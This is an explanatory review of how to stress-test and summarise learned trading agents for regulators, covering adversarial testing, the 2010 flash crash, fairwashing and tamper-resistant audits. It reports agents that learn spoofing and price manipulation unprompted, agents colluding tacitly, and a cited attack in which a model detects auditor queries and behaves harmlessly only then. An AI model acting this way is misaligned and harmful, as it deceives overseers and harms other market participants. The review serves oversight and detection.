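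There is little public evidence that any of these simulators can reproduce a real crisis it was not built around. Ishbulatov proposes comparing simulated markets with historical episodes of stress, but has not yet built the simulator. For now, simulated crises are more useful for exposing errors in a summary than for showing that it has none. If the agent does something unexpected in a plausible simulated state, the firm learns something about the policy even if the path to that state was unrealistic.

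### Searching for the worst path

People tend to design test scenarios around dangers they have already thought of. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* tested its market-making agent on spells of one-sided buying or selling that lasted up to four times as long as in training, and let the pressure carry over from one spell to the next. The agent remained profitable on average, but its profits fell and its bad results got worse. The tests measured profit, so they do not show whether the agent's behaviour changed.

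In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018), a program searches for scenarios in which a system fails. It needs a simulator but no access to the system's internals. At each step, the program picks a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the system responds. The simulator then returns how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred (*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, 2020). The program is a reinforcement learning agent whose reward favours likely disturbances that lead to a failure, so it looks for the most probable way for the system to fail. Lee used it to find likely near-collisions between aircraft fitted with a prototype collision-avoidance system.

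To test a policy summary, a firm could count any decision that the summary gets wrong as a failure. The program would then search for a series of disturbances $x_1,\dots,x_T$, such as cancellations or large sales by other traders, that solves

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\pi(s_T)\neq\pi(s_T)$$

Here $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of a disturbance in the current state, and the condition on the right means that the summary predicts the wrong action at the end. Suppose the summary fails after three waves of cancellations, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and also after a single shock with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The search would report the cancellations because all three together are 100 times as likely as the shock, and a risk controller would probably rather know about them. However, the ranking depends on the simulator's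 probabilities, which are least reliable in rare conditions.

Lee also describes a version that finds failures that occur in one system but not another. A firm could use it to compare the agent with a simple program that follows the summary, searching for markets in which only the agent sells into a thin book. The firm could compare the agent before and after retraining in the same way.

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used an adversary to train a market maker. In their simplified market, the price moves at random around a trend, and the rate at which other traders accept a quote falls with its distance $\delta$ from the current price:

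$$\lambda=A\,e^{-k\delta}$$

The adversary earned whatever the market maker lost. At each of 200 steps, it could set the trend, the arrival rate $A$ and the sensitivity $k$, each within limits. For example, raising $k$ from its normal value of 1.5 to its maximum of 1.875 cuts the rate of trades at a distance of 1 by about 31%.

Market makers trained under fixed conditions earned the same average profit when Spooner and Savani varied the conditions at random, but the variance of their profit rose by 98.1%, which a firm that checked only the average would have missed. Training under random conditions helped only a little, as the variance still rose by 86.0%. Training against an adversary worked much better. In tests under the original fixed conditions, the market maker's average profit was about 3% lower and the standard deviation of its profit was 44% lower.

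The adversary controlled the price trend, pushing it down when the market maker held the asset and up when the market maker had sold short. This behaviour was easy to put into words, and a compliance officer could read it as the market maker's main weakness, which took a search to find. But the simulated market had fixed volatility and no detailed order book, so it could not be used to test a rule like "withdraws at five ticks".

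Later work has extended the approach. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) describes an adversary that moves the agent's quotes directly, and *Robust Market Making* (2025) lets the market maker decline to quote. Unlike testing alone, training against an adversary changes the policy, so a firm that does it needs a new summary afterwards.

### What studies have measured across market conditions

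No published study appears to have scored a summary of a trading policy separately in calm and stressed markets. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 either covers other financial models or measures something other than fidelity.

*RegimeFolio* (2025) and *SAMP-HDRL* (2025) examine which inputs influence a portfolio system in different market conditions. In *RegimeFolio*, volatility measures mattered most in volatile markets and price momentum in stable ones. Attribution scores like these do not show whether a reader could predict the system's decisions.

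*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) studied credit-risk models. Small, deliberate changes to the inputs reduced accuracy almost twice as much in models for stressed periods as in models for calm ones. Baviskar also proposed an index of how much a model's explanations change when somebody tampers with its inputs. But an explanation can stay the same and be wrong throughout. The study also used a separate model for each period, so it did not test whether an explanation from calm times still holds under stress.

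*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) measured fidelity over time for a system that detects payment fraud. The system's explanations list the inputs that contributed most to a suspicious score. Ozechi replaced the top five inputs with typical values and measured how far the score moved, because replacing the inputs named in a faithful explanation should change the score. Over four successive periods, this effect shrank by 9.1% for a model that stayed fixed and by 3.5% to 10.7% across all the models. The ranking of inputs hardly changed, so a supervisor who only checked whether the explanations looked the same would have missed the decline.

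Old explanations also fitted retrained models less well. The inputs they named moved the new model's score only 72% to 77% as much as the inputs named in fresh explanations. This supports rewriting a summary after each retraining, but the evidence comes from one dataset that changed gradually. A market's spread can widen from one tick to five overnight, so the modest decline in this study can't be used to predict how much worse a trading firm's old summaries would fit.

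### Showing readers unfamiliar situations

The readers of a summary also need testing on stressed markets, and clips of ordinary trading may prepare them badly. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) describes showing people how an agent behaved in situations outside its training. The agent had learned to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, starting from the top-left room. The researchers ran the agent, paused it at a random point and let a second program steer it somewhere new. They then returned control to the agent and recorded what it did. Steering the agent there, instead of placing it, ensured that the clips showed only situations that could arise.

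People recruited online each watched ten clips of random episodes, critical states or these new situations. They then answered ten questions on one of two tasks. In the first, the agent started in a room where it usually failed, and participants had to pick its real behaviour from three videos. In the second, they predicted whether the agent would reach its goal from various rooms.

| Clips shown | Picked the right video (10 people per group) | Predicted success or failure (17 to 21 people per group) |
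|---|---:|---:|
| Random episodes | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| New situations | 36% | 69% |

The new situations made a statistically significant difference only in the first task, and even there the participants who saw them barely beat the 33% expected from guessing. The other two groups did far worse than guessing. Their clips never showed the agent in the room where it failed, and one of the wrong videos showed it succeeding there. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants seemed to assume an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Someone who has watched the example agent quote smoothly for 499 days could easily assume the same about the stressed day.

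A trading firm could copy the method by having a simulator cancel other traders' orders until the spread reaches five ticks, then letting the example agent take over. The clip would correctly show the agent starting to sell. However, Frost and colleagues expect their method to help when an agent starts from a new place in a familiar environment, and probably not when the whole environment works differently. If the simulated market is otherwise still calm, new buyers will arrive after the first 20 lots, and the clip will show the agent selling the other 20 at a price it would not get in a stressed market.

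## Finding the conditions that the summary leaves out

The example agent's withdrawal was easy to find because the invented log contains a stressed day. A real firm has to look for decisive conditions without knowing what they are. These are circumstances that change the agent's behaviour enough to change the reader's judgement of it. How the firm should search depends on why the summary leaves them out. The evidence comes from one real market crash, several simulations of trading agents, and a search method tested on a game and a driving simulator.

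### A limit that does not exist

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. Shortly before this flash crash, a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program followed a human-written rule to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. These details come from the official report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Flash Crash report released* (Can Turtles Fly, 2010) reprints the report's executive summary.

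The same fund had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms that took price, time and volume into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

A summary that read "sells 75,000 contracts at 9% of market volume" would have predicted the program's behaviour correctly throughout the crash. It would still have misled a supervisor who assumed that the program would stop or slow down if prices collapsed. The market must trade about 833,000 contracts for the program to sell 75,000 at 9% of volume. That takes about five hours at 2,800 contracts a minute, and 20 minutes at 42,000.

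Volume was also a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, the program would have to sell another 2,430 contracts in response to that volume alone, but the buy orders left in the book covered fewer than 1,050. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices stabilised. The program kept selling for about six minutes while prices rose.

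The sentence "Quotes on both sides of the book" in the firm's draft summary of the example agent also needs a maximum distance from the mid-price. It would have been true of some market makers in the crash, who met their duty to quote on both sides with "stub quotes", which are orders so far from the market price that nobody expects them to trade. When the other orders disappeared, shares traded at prices as low as one cent and as high as $100,000.

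Investigators still disagree about how much the sell program caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues recount that the data firm Nanex believed the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its sell orders were market orders. In their own paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that a breakdown in trading between venues left the fund dependent on local buyers.

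In 2015, US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by spoofing. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, analysed the order book millisecond by millisecond and considered this highly unlikely. Sarao's orders sat far from the market price, where imbalances had almost no relationship with later price moves. They found regulators' earlier account of the crash consistent with the data, but warned that nobody can rerun the day and that researchers lack the specifications of the algorithms active at the time. Policy summaries kept on file would have provided some of that missing information.

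Kirilenko and colleagues also offer rare evidence on whether traders' behaviour changes in a real crisis. The relationship between price moves and changes in holdings was the same for high-frequency traders during the crash as on the three days before, but it changed for slower market makers. An account of the high-frequency traders based on ordinary days might therefore have stayed accurate, but readers would also have needed to know how little these traders could absorb. Together with the slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts net.

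The firm can go through the usual limits (price, size, speed, duration and loss) and record whether the agent has each one. For the fund's program, this would have added the sentence "It has no price limit, and if market volume rises fifteenfold, so does its selling" to the summary.

### Harm that no single order shows

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, studied whether an agent that only seeks profit would discover spoofing. Byrd first wrote a spoofing policy by hand for a simulated market. Its main rules were roughly as follows:

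- If you hold no shares and the price is good, buy some.
- While you hold shares, keep further buy orders just below the best bid, and move them when the market moves.
- When you reach your profit target or loss limit, sell.
- Once you hold no shares, cancel your open orders.

A reader can predict the agent's orders from these rules, and none of the rules sounds illegal. But the waiting buy orders are there to make demand look stronger, never to trade. The apparent demand raises the price at which the agent sells.

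Byrd then trained a network to detect spoofing from sequences of 20 actions by the same trader. The order matters because buying at market, placing three bids, selling and then cancelling the three bids looks like spoofing, but the same eight actions in a different order may not.

The market contained 1,000 traders with their own estimates of the share's value and ten high-frequency traders that predicted prices from imbalances in the order book. Byrd added a learning agent that could buy or sell at market, place a bid just below the best one, cancel or renew its bids, or do nothing. Its reward was its realised profit minus a small fee for each request to the exchange. The detector scored the agent's behaviour from 0 to 1, where a higher score meant the behaviour was more like spoofing.

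| Agent | Average detector score | Average daily profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hand-written honest rules | 0.000 | $517 |
| Hand-written spoofing rules | 0.842 | $48,627 |
| Learning agent that cannot place or cancel waiting orders | 0.000 | $405 |
| Learning agent with all actions | 0.755 | $61,764 |
| Same, but less likely to choose actions the detector flags | 0.043 | $21,871 |
| Same, but with less reward for profits the detector flags | 0.072 | $19,987 |

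The unrestricted agent learned to spoof without being told to, and its profit came mainly from the high-frequency traders. Byrd had checked beforehand that spoofing would be profitable in this market, so the experiment does not show how often agents would discover it in real markets.

The last two agents are also somewhat suspect, because they earned about 40 times as much as the honest ones and the detector had learned from only one hand-written strategy. They may have found a form of manipulation that the detector misses. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can only discourage behaviour the detector recognises.

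A summary can reveal such a pattern if it reports what happens to orders as well as when the agent places them. A compliance officer would want to know what share of its bids Byrd's agent cancels and how often it cancels them just after selling. Byrd notes that US guidance on spoofing excludes reckless trading, so accidental spoofing by a learning agent may not currently be a violation there, but the firm would still want to find it before its counterparties do.

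### Profit from the agent's own price impact

An agent can also move prices with trades that it fully intends to make. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent in a market model where this can be profitable. The agent started with no holdings and had to end with none after 21 steps. It observed only its holdings, the time and the price. In the model, a trade of size $v$ moves the price permanently by

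$$f(v)=\theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v)\,|v|^{0.1}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant. Under this formula, a trade 20 times as large moves the price only about 1.35 times as far. Twenty equal purchases therefore raise the price by 20 units of impact, and selling everything at once lowers it by only 1.35. Large trades also have a temporary cost that grows with the square of their size. With the study's numbers, this plan makes an expected profit only if each purchase is smaller than about 0.14 units, although the agent could trade up to 15.

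The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last one. In 1,000 test runs at each of three levels of volatility, its average profit was tiny but statistically distinguishable from zero at the lower two. At the highest level, no method made a reliable profit. At the middle level, the agent earned more than a conventional method that knew the form of the market model but had to estimate its parameters, even when that method had ten times as much data. At the lowest level, the conventional method with the larger dataset earned more than the agent.

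However, part of the training reward favoured buying at every step. When the researchers reversed the sign of that part, the agent sold first. The steady buying therefore came partly from the reward's design, so this is weaker evidence than Byrd's that an agent will learn manipulation by seeking profit alone.

"Buys steadily, then sells everything" is an accurate summary of this agent, but it could also describe an investor who changed their mind. The firm can tell the difference by simulating the agent twice, once with and once without the lasting effect of its own trades on the price. If the profit disappears in the second run, the firm should add to the summary that the agent makes its money by moving the price.

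### Behaviour that appears only between agents

Some behaviour cannot appear when the firm tests one agent alone. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated markets in which several learning agents traded on private information about an asset's value. Each period had a new asset, whose true value became known at the end of the period. Other traders bought and sold at random, a market maker set the price, and another group of investors ignored news.

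If all the agents trade aggressively on their information, the price quickly reflects it and each earns less than if they had all held back. But when they all hold back, any one of them could gain in the short run by trading harder. The agents learned to hold back without communicating or being programmed to cooperate, and they earned more than they would in a competitive market. Dou and colleagues found that this happened in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was.

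When there was little random trading, prices revealed what the other agents had done. Each agent's inputs included the last price and the last asset's true value. The agents kept trading cautiously as long as the price moved only moderately in response to the news. If it moved sharply, they all switched to aggressive trading for a time, which punished any agent that had stopped trading cautiously.

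This pattern emerged gradually in training. Aggressive trading looked profitable at first, while the other agents were still acting at random, but became less profitable once all the agents traded that way. Through occasional experiments, the agents then learned that caution was more profitable after moderate price moves. Caution also led to more moderate price moves, which reinforced it.

With a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy for the punishment strategy to work, but the agents still held back because of a flaw in their learning. When an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the agent chose it less often, so it rarely collected the evidence that would have corrected its low estimate of that trade. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the punishment strategy.

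A summary based on one agent's ordinary trading might read "trades moderately on its forecasts". For the agents that punish, this omits the switch to aggressive trading after a sharp price move. For the others, it is accurate but doesn't show that the agent and its rivals are making the market less competitive. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) lists lower liquidity and less informative prices among the effects.

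Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion" because colluding means having a secret agreement, which their paper rules out. Dou and colleagues define AI collusion by its results and argue that existing law largely fails to address it because the law focuses on communication and shared intent. They told Fortune (2025) that regulators have looked for communication because they believe people cannot sustain price-fixing without it. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, define collusion in product markets as responding to a rival's price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. The punishment strategy seems to meet a similar test, but the caution that comes from poor learning does not.

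Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, raises another objection, asking whether real firms train agents for so long, have enough data, and face the same market conditions from one episode to the next. Dou and colleagues obtained their results across a wide range of market and training settings, so the results are unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of settings, but they do not show that real agents would have enough time to learn the pattern. Yang also mentions a 2024 study by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which market makers trained with the same basic method did not undercut one another's prices. Goldstein describes later work in which agents that plan ahead learn to create price bubbles together and then cause crash-like reversals as they sell.

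A supervisor can leave the dispute over the word to lawyers. The firm can test for the behaviour by running several copies of its agent together, forcing one to trade aggressively for a few periods, and watching how the others respond. For the example agent, this means making one copy quote a narrower spread. If the others briefly quote even narrower ones and then all the copies return to the wider spread, the summary needs a sentence about this response.

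### Inputs that the summary ignores

Byrd's spoofing agent also shows how a summary can leave out an important input, in this case the agent's own holdings. A bid just below the best one is an ordinary attempt to buy if the agent holds no shares, but bait if it has shares to sell. A summary that mentions only market conditions doesn't distinguish the two cases. Similarly, a summary that omits the last price would make the agents of Dou and colleagues look erratic, because they respond to the same news differently depending on that price.

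The firm can find inputs that the summary leaves out by grouping decisions that match on everything the summary mentions, then looking for groups in which the agent's actions differ. On its stressed day, the example agent sells 20 lots when the spread is six ticks. If the spread is six ticks again that afternoon, the agent does nothing because it has no lots left. A summary that names only the spread is therefore incomplete, because the agent's action also depends on its holdings.

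The draft's sentence on volatile markets has a similar gap. It states that the agent quotes only on the side that reduces its holdings, but when the agent has no holdings, neither side reduces them.

### How DISAGREEMENTS compares two agents

Checking each of these possibilities by hand would be slow. *I Don't Think So*, by Amitai and Amir, introduces an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that automatically finds situations in which two agents act differently. It works as follows:

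1. One agent, the leader, acts in a simulator. At every step, the algorithm also asks the other agent, the disagreer, what it would do.
2. When their choices differ, the algorithm saves the state and lets the disagreer act alone for a few steps.
3. It records where the disagreer ends up, returns to the saved state and continues with the leader.
4. After several episodes, the agents swap roles and the algorithm repeats the process.
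5. It ranks the disagreements by importance and shows the top ones as pairs of clips, leaving out clips that overlap too much.

Swapping roles matters because the leader determines which states the search reaches.

The importance of a disagreement depends on where it leads. Two driving agents may each rate the other's choice as poor, one overtaking on the left and the other on the right, and then end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore compare the states that the agents reach after $h$ steps:

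$$\mathrm{Im}=\left|V(s^{L}_{h})-V(s^{D}_{h})\right|,\qquad V(s)=V^{L}(s)+V^{D}(s)$$

Here $s^{L}_{h}$ and $s^{D}_{h}$ are the states the leader and the disagreer reach. $V^{L}$ and $V^{D}$ are the agents' own estimates of how good a state is, which the researchers first convert to a common scale.

In the first user study, 74 people watched pairs of agents play Frogger and chose the better player in each pair. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the other two about 50,000. For all three pairs, people who saw DISAGREEMENTS clips were significantly more likely to choose correctly than people who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS clips of each agent. Some HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because of a single clip in which it jumped back and forth between logs.

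In the second study, 45 people judged which of two driving agents had more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance. They did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS in one of the two comparisons, but mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips for one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. They had no clear preference for either method, and were no more confident with DISAGREEMENTS despite their better results. Neither study involved trading or asked people to correct a written summary.

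### Searching for the missing clause

To adapt the method, the firm can replace one of the agents with a simple program that follows the summary, or with the surrogate if the summary came from one. This program has no estimates of its own, so the firm has to measure importance in another way, preferably by simulating how much money each choice would make or lose. The search then goes through these steps:

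1. Run the agent and the summary's program side by side, with each leading in turn.
2. Record every decision on which they differ, with the full state, including holdings and memory.
3. Rank the disagreements by cost, and again by the quantity traded relative to the depth of the book.
4. Fit a short rule, such as a small decision tree, that separates the disagreements from the other decisions.
5. Turn the rule into a clause, add it to the summary and start again.

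Ranking disagreements by cost matters for the same reason as in VIPER. If the firm starts with the sentence "the agent always quotes on both sides" and has room for one more clause, a search that counts disagreements would add the exception for volatile markets, while one that ranks them by cost would add the exception for the stressed day.

The draft summary already covers volatile markets, so the search for conditions it leaves out finds only the 200 stressed decisions. All of these have a spread of at least five ticks, and none of the other 99,800 decisions has a spread above two, so a short rule separates them. That rule supplies the draft's one missing clause, which is that the agent withdraws its quotes and sells at market when the spread is five ticks or more. The firm still has to check the exact threshold, as with any fitted tree.

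Letting the summary's program make the decisions produces more evidence about the agent's sales. When the agent makes them, it sells everything in two decisions, so the search records only two sales. The summary's program only offers its lots, and it may still hold most of them hours later. Each time the algorithm records what the agent would do in that position, the agent's choice is to sell at market. The firm could collect up to 200 examples this way and check whether the agent always sells 20 lots at a time, though all the examples would come from one day.

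A second round finds no disagreements in the log. With a real agent, some would nearly always remain, and each clause added to remove them makes the summary longer. The firm can stop when the remaining disagreements cost it little and barely affect other traders, and report how many are left.

### When the actions match but the reader is still misled

Comparing actions works well when a summary predicts the wrong action. It would not have revealed a problem with an accurate summary of the flash crash program or of Byrd's spoofing rules, because the predicted and actual actions would have matched. In such cases, the firm has to compare something other than actions.

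| What is missing | What to compare |
|---|---|
| A limit | The agent, and a program that a new reader writes from the summary, including any limits they assume |
| A pattern across orders | The agent's cancellations and order sequences, and those of an honest trader |
| Profit from moving the price | The agent's profit with and without its lasting effect on prices |
| A response to other agents | Several copies of the agent, before and after one of them changes its behaviour |
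| An input | Decisions that look identical in the summary but lead to different actions |

The new reader in the first row should be someone who has not worked on the agent. A risk controller who turned "sells at 9% of market volume" into a program might well have added "and stops if the price falls 2%". On 6 May 2010, the controller's program would have stopped while the real one kept selling, and the search would have recorded the difference.

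All these omissions can happen in good faith, but a search that the firm runs itself will not expose deliberate ones.

### Listing what was never tested

The search can find an omitted condition only if one of the tested situations triggers it. If none of them has a spread of five ticks, the search will find nothing missing from the draft.

Testing every combination of conditions is possible only for very simple agents. Byrd's agent describes its situation with at most seven yes-or-no conditions, so it can face at most 128 situations. Twenty such conditions have over a million combinations, but they form only 190 pairs. Each pair has four possible settings, so a firm could test all 760 settings. It would then catch any behaviour that depends on two conditions, but could miss behaviour that depends on three, such as a wide spread, a short position and the last minutes of trading.

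The summary should therefore end with a list of relevant conditions that the firm has not tested. The one-line imbalance rule, for instance, would need a note that its researchers never tested it with trading costs. For the example agent, the list could read:

> The tests did not cover stressed markets when the agent has sold short and would have to buy, volatile markets when it has no holdings, spreads wider than those on the one stressed day, trading alongside copies of itself, or the loss of a data feed.

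The first item matters because the agent started its only stressed day with 40 lots to sell. If it had been short, it might have bought at market and pushed prices up. A risk controller who reads the list can ask the firm to test that case, or forbid short positions until it has.

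## Deciding how far a regulator can rely on the summary

A regulator who receives the summary has not seen the tests behind it and knows that the firm wants to keep trading. They must decide what to ask, how much to check and which decisions to base on the answers. Economists have a theory about what to ask, and computer scientists have measured how badly a plausible explanation can mislead. Nearly all their evidence comes from lending, bail and census data.

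### Asking about the conflict of interest

*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), by the economists Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, models a regulator and a firm whose algorithm is too complex to describe in full. The regulator sees only a short description, such as a formula that approximates the algorithm with a few variables. It decides what this description must look like, and the firm then chooses its preferred algorithm from those that fit.

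Many algorithms share the same description, so the firm obeys in the part the regulator can see and does what it likes in the rest. Let $f(s)$ be what the firm wants the algorithm to do in state $s$, and $g(s)$ what the regulator wants. If both sides measure their losses by squared differences and the description is a linear formula in a few features $x(s)$, the regulator's remaining loss is

$$L(x)=\min_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(s)-g(s)-\beta^{\top}x(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

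where $\beta$ is the set of weights that makes the expression smallest. The best features to ask about are therefore the ones that predict where the firm and the regulator disagree. Features that describe the algorithm's general behaviour may be of no use, because the two sides may agree on most of it.

Suppose a regulator accepts how the example agent trades in calm and volatile markets, but wants it to keep quoting on one side in stressed ones. The regulator can set a target for only one figure, the average number of sides the agent quotes on when the spread is above some threshold. A tool that looks for the most informative threshold would separate spreads of one tick from wider ones, because that split accounts for 93% of the variation in the number of sides. A threshold of five ticks accounts for only 31%.

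So the regulator requires the agent to quote on an average of one side across all decisions where the spread is above one tick. The agent quotes on one side in 1,800 of these decisions and on neither side in the other 200, which leaves it 200 sides short. The firm could make up the shortfall by quoting on one side in the 200 decisions on the stressed day, at €500 each, or by quoting on both sides in 200 volatile decisions, at €10 each. It will choose the second option, which costs €2,000 instead of €100,000, and the agent will still withdraw under stress. If the regulator sets the same target only for spreads of five ticks or more, the firm can't use cheap decisions to offset the expensive ones.

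The theory also covers banning complex algorithms. Allowing them and checking a description is better for the regulator when the disagreement is easier to describe than everything the regulator wants the algorithm to do.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested this on about 300,000 US credit files from 2012, with 518 variables each. In their simulation, a lender wants to predict repayment accurately, while the regulator also wants minority applicants to get scores similar to everyone else's. An unrestricted complex model gave majority applicants an approval rate 4.5 percentage points higher than minority applicants. Restrictions on five variables that best described repayment cut the gap to 0.9 points, and restrictions on five that best predicted minority status cut it almost to zero. When the lender had to use a simple five-variable formula, the gap was 1.8 points and the predictions were less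 accurate than under either set of restrictions.

The choice of variables mattered much less in another of the researchers' tests, which is closer to market stress. The regulator cared only about accuracy in a downturn, while the lender gave it a weight of 20%. General variables closed 81% of the gap in downturn accuracy between the lender's preferred model and the regulator's, and targeted ones closed 84%. The downturn was hypothetical, since the researchers assumed that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in it and all repay in good times.

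### Where the theory fits trading

The theory is most useful when the regulator already knows what the conflict is. For example, a market maker saves money by leaving a falling market while other traders bear the cost, and a firm may profit from orders that mislead. The regulator can then ask when the agent stops quoting and how often it cancels orders just after trading on the other side. But a regulator who had never heard of agents learning to restrain their trading together, as in Dou and colleagues' simulations, would not think to ask about it. The regulator therefore needs a general description of the agent's behaviour as well as answers to targeted questions.

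Several of the theory's assumptions fail in trading. The formal results assume the regulator knows the data as well as the firm does, but a real regulator knows much less about the agent's history. A trading agent's sale also changes the prices everyone else gets, and other agents react to it, whereas a lender's score for one applicant doesn't affect whether another repays.

One result would be dangerous if a regulator applied it to trading unchanged. If the firm and the regulator agree on the right action in every state and differ only in how much they care about each kind of market, the theory calls for no restrictions, because a flexible model can take the right action in every state. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess point out that this ignores limited data. The example agent has seen one stressed day in 500, so it may behave badly under stress even by the firm's own standards.

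The theory also takes for granted that the description is an accurate one. In practice the firm writes it.

### How a faithful summary can flatter

A firm can mislead a regulator with a summary that matches the agent's behaviour on every recorded day. Suppose the trading venue declared exceptional circumstances on the example agent's stressed day, releasing market makers from their duty to quote. The firm could then write "the agent withdraws only when the venue has declared exceptional circumstances". This summary would score 100% on the log and make the agent appear fully compliant. But the agent reacts to the spread, so it will also withdraw when the spread reaches five ticks and the venue has made no such declaration.

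*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that a firm could automate this kind of choice. The program takes an unfair model and generates many short lists of rules that imitate it, scoring each list on its errors, its length and how unfair it looks. A dishonest firm can then show the auditor the list it likes best. One model in the paper used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and the share of men it predicted would do so differed from the share of women by 13 percentage points. The chosen list agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. A standard method of ranking inputs by influence placed gender second for the model and last for the list.

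The trick was harder on criminal records, where the best list matched only 74.8% of the model's predictions. But in a larger follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues produced explanations that halved the apparent unfairness and still matched at least 90% of decisions on three of four datasets. These misleading explanations also worked about as well on new people and on other models trained for the same task. A regulator therefore can't rely on new data to expose a flattering summary.

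A trading firm would need even less room, because a summary can be wrong about the example agent's whole stressed day and still score 99.8%.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether experts see through such explanations, using law students who knew something about bail decisions. They built a model whose rules used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend, and wrote three explanations of it. Each of 41 students saw either the rules themselves or one explanation, and decided whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

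| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with relevant criminal history only | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, but the differences between them were very large. The explanations could leave out race and gender and still be accurate because other inputs carried much the same information, just as the venue's declaration can stand in for the spread. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

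Another six students could ask the model for explanations from different angles, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that a regulator should be able to question the firm's model as well as read about it.

Later research has made the problem look harder. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack in which a model detects an auditor's queries because they don't resemble real data, and behaves harmlessly when responding to them. It also cites a proof that a firm can fairwash even when its model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards.

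Two checks offer partial defences. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) mentions comparing an explanation's fidelity across groups of people. Large differences can be a sign of fairwashing, though an honest explanation has some differences too. Comparing fidelity across types of market would expose the firm's draft. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) presents a measure that gave correct explanations higher scores than manipulated ones whenever the researchers replicated a well-known attack. But the measure is for claims about which inputs matter most, and a regulator mainly needs to check claims about what the agent does.

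### Letting the regulator choose the tests

A regulator can make it much harder for a firm to describe its policy too favourably by choosing the test situations after the firm has filed its summary. To test the sentence about exceptional circumstances, the regulator would need only one situation, with a spread of five ticks and no declaration from the venue.

The firm may still lie about the results. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. They also calculate that in an audit of 400 people, half from each of two groups, a firm can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers.

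One protection is to include some situations for which the regulator already knows the true answer. If the firm falsifies $m$ of $n$ answers and the regulator has planted $k$ such situations, the chance of catching it is

$$P=1-\Big(1-q\,\frac{m}{n}\Big)^{k}$$

where $q$ is the probability that the firm fails to recognise a planted situation.

Suppose the regulator draws 400 situations at random from the example agent's log and already knows the answers to 20 of them. About one of the 400 will come from the stressed day, so the firm can hide the withdrawal with one false answer. If the firm cannot tell which 20 answers the regulator knows, the regulator has only a 5% chance of catching the false one. If the regulator instead makes a third of the 400 situations stressed, the firm has to falsify 133 answers, and the chance of catching at least one rises above 99.9%. That chance is still 97%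 if the firm recognises half of the 20 situations.

The known answers could come from the venue's order records, which show what the agent did. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) explores the same principle, that an auditor needs some idea of what honest answers look like to spot false ones. In trading, though, the firm also knows what happened on its stressed days, so it could answer truthfully about the recorded day and falsely about all the invented ones.

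Godinot and colleagues propose having the firm answer many more questions than the auditor will use, with a cryptographic method that lets the auditor read selected answers without revealing which ones. A firm that wants to cheat then has to falsify far more answers. The researchers developed the method for fairness audits of models that give yes-or-no answers, and nobody seems to have adapted it to a policy that makes a series of linked decisions.

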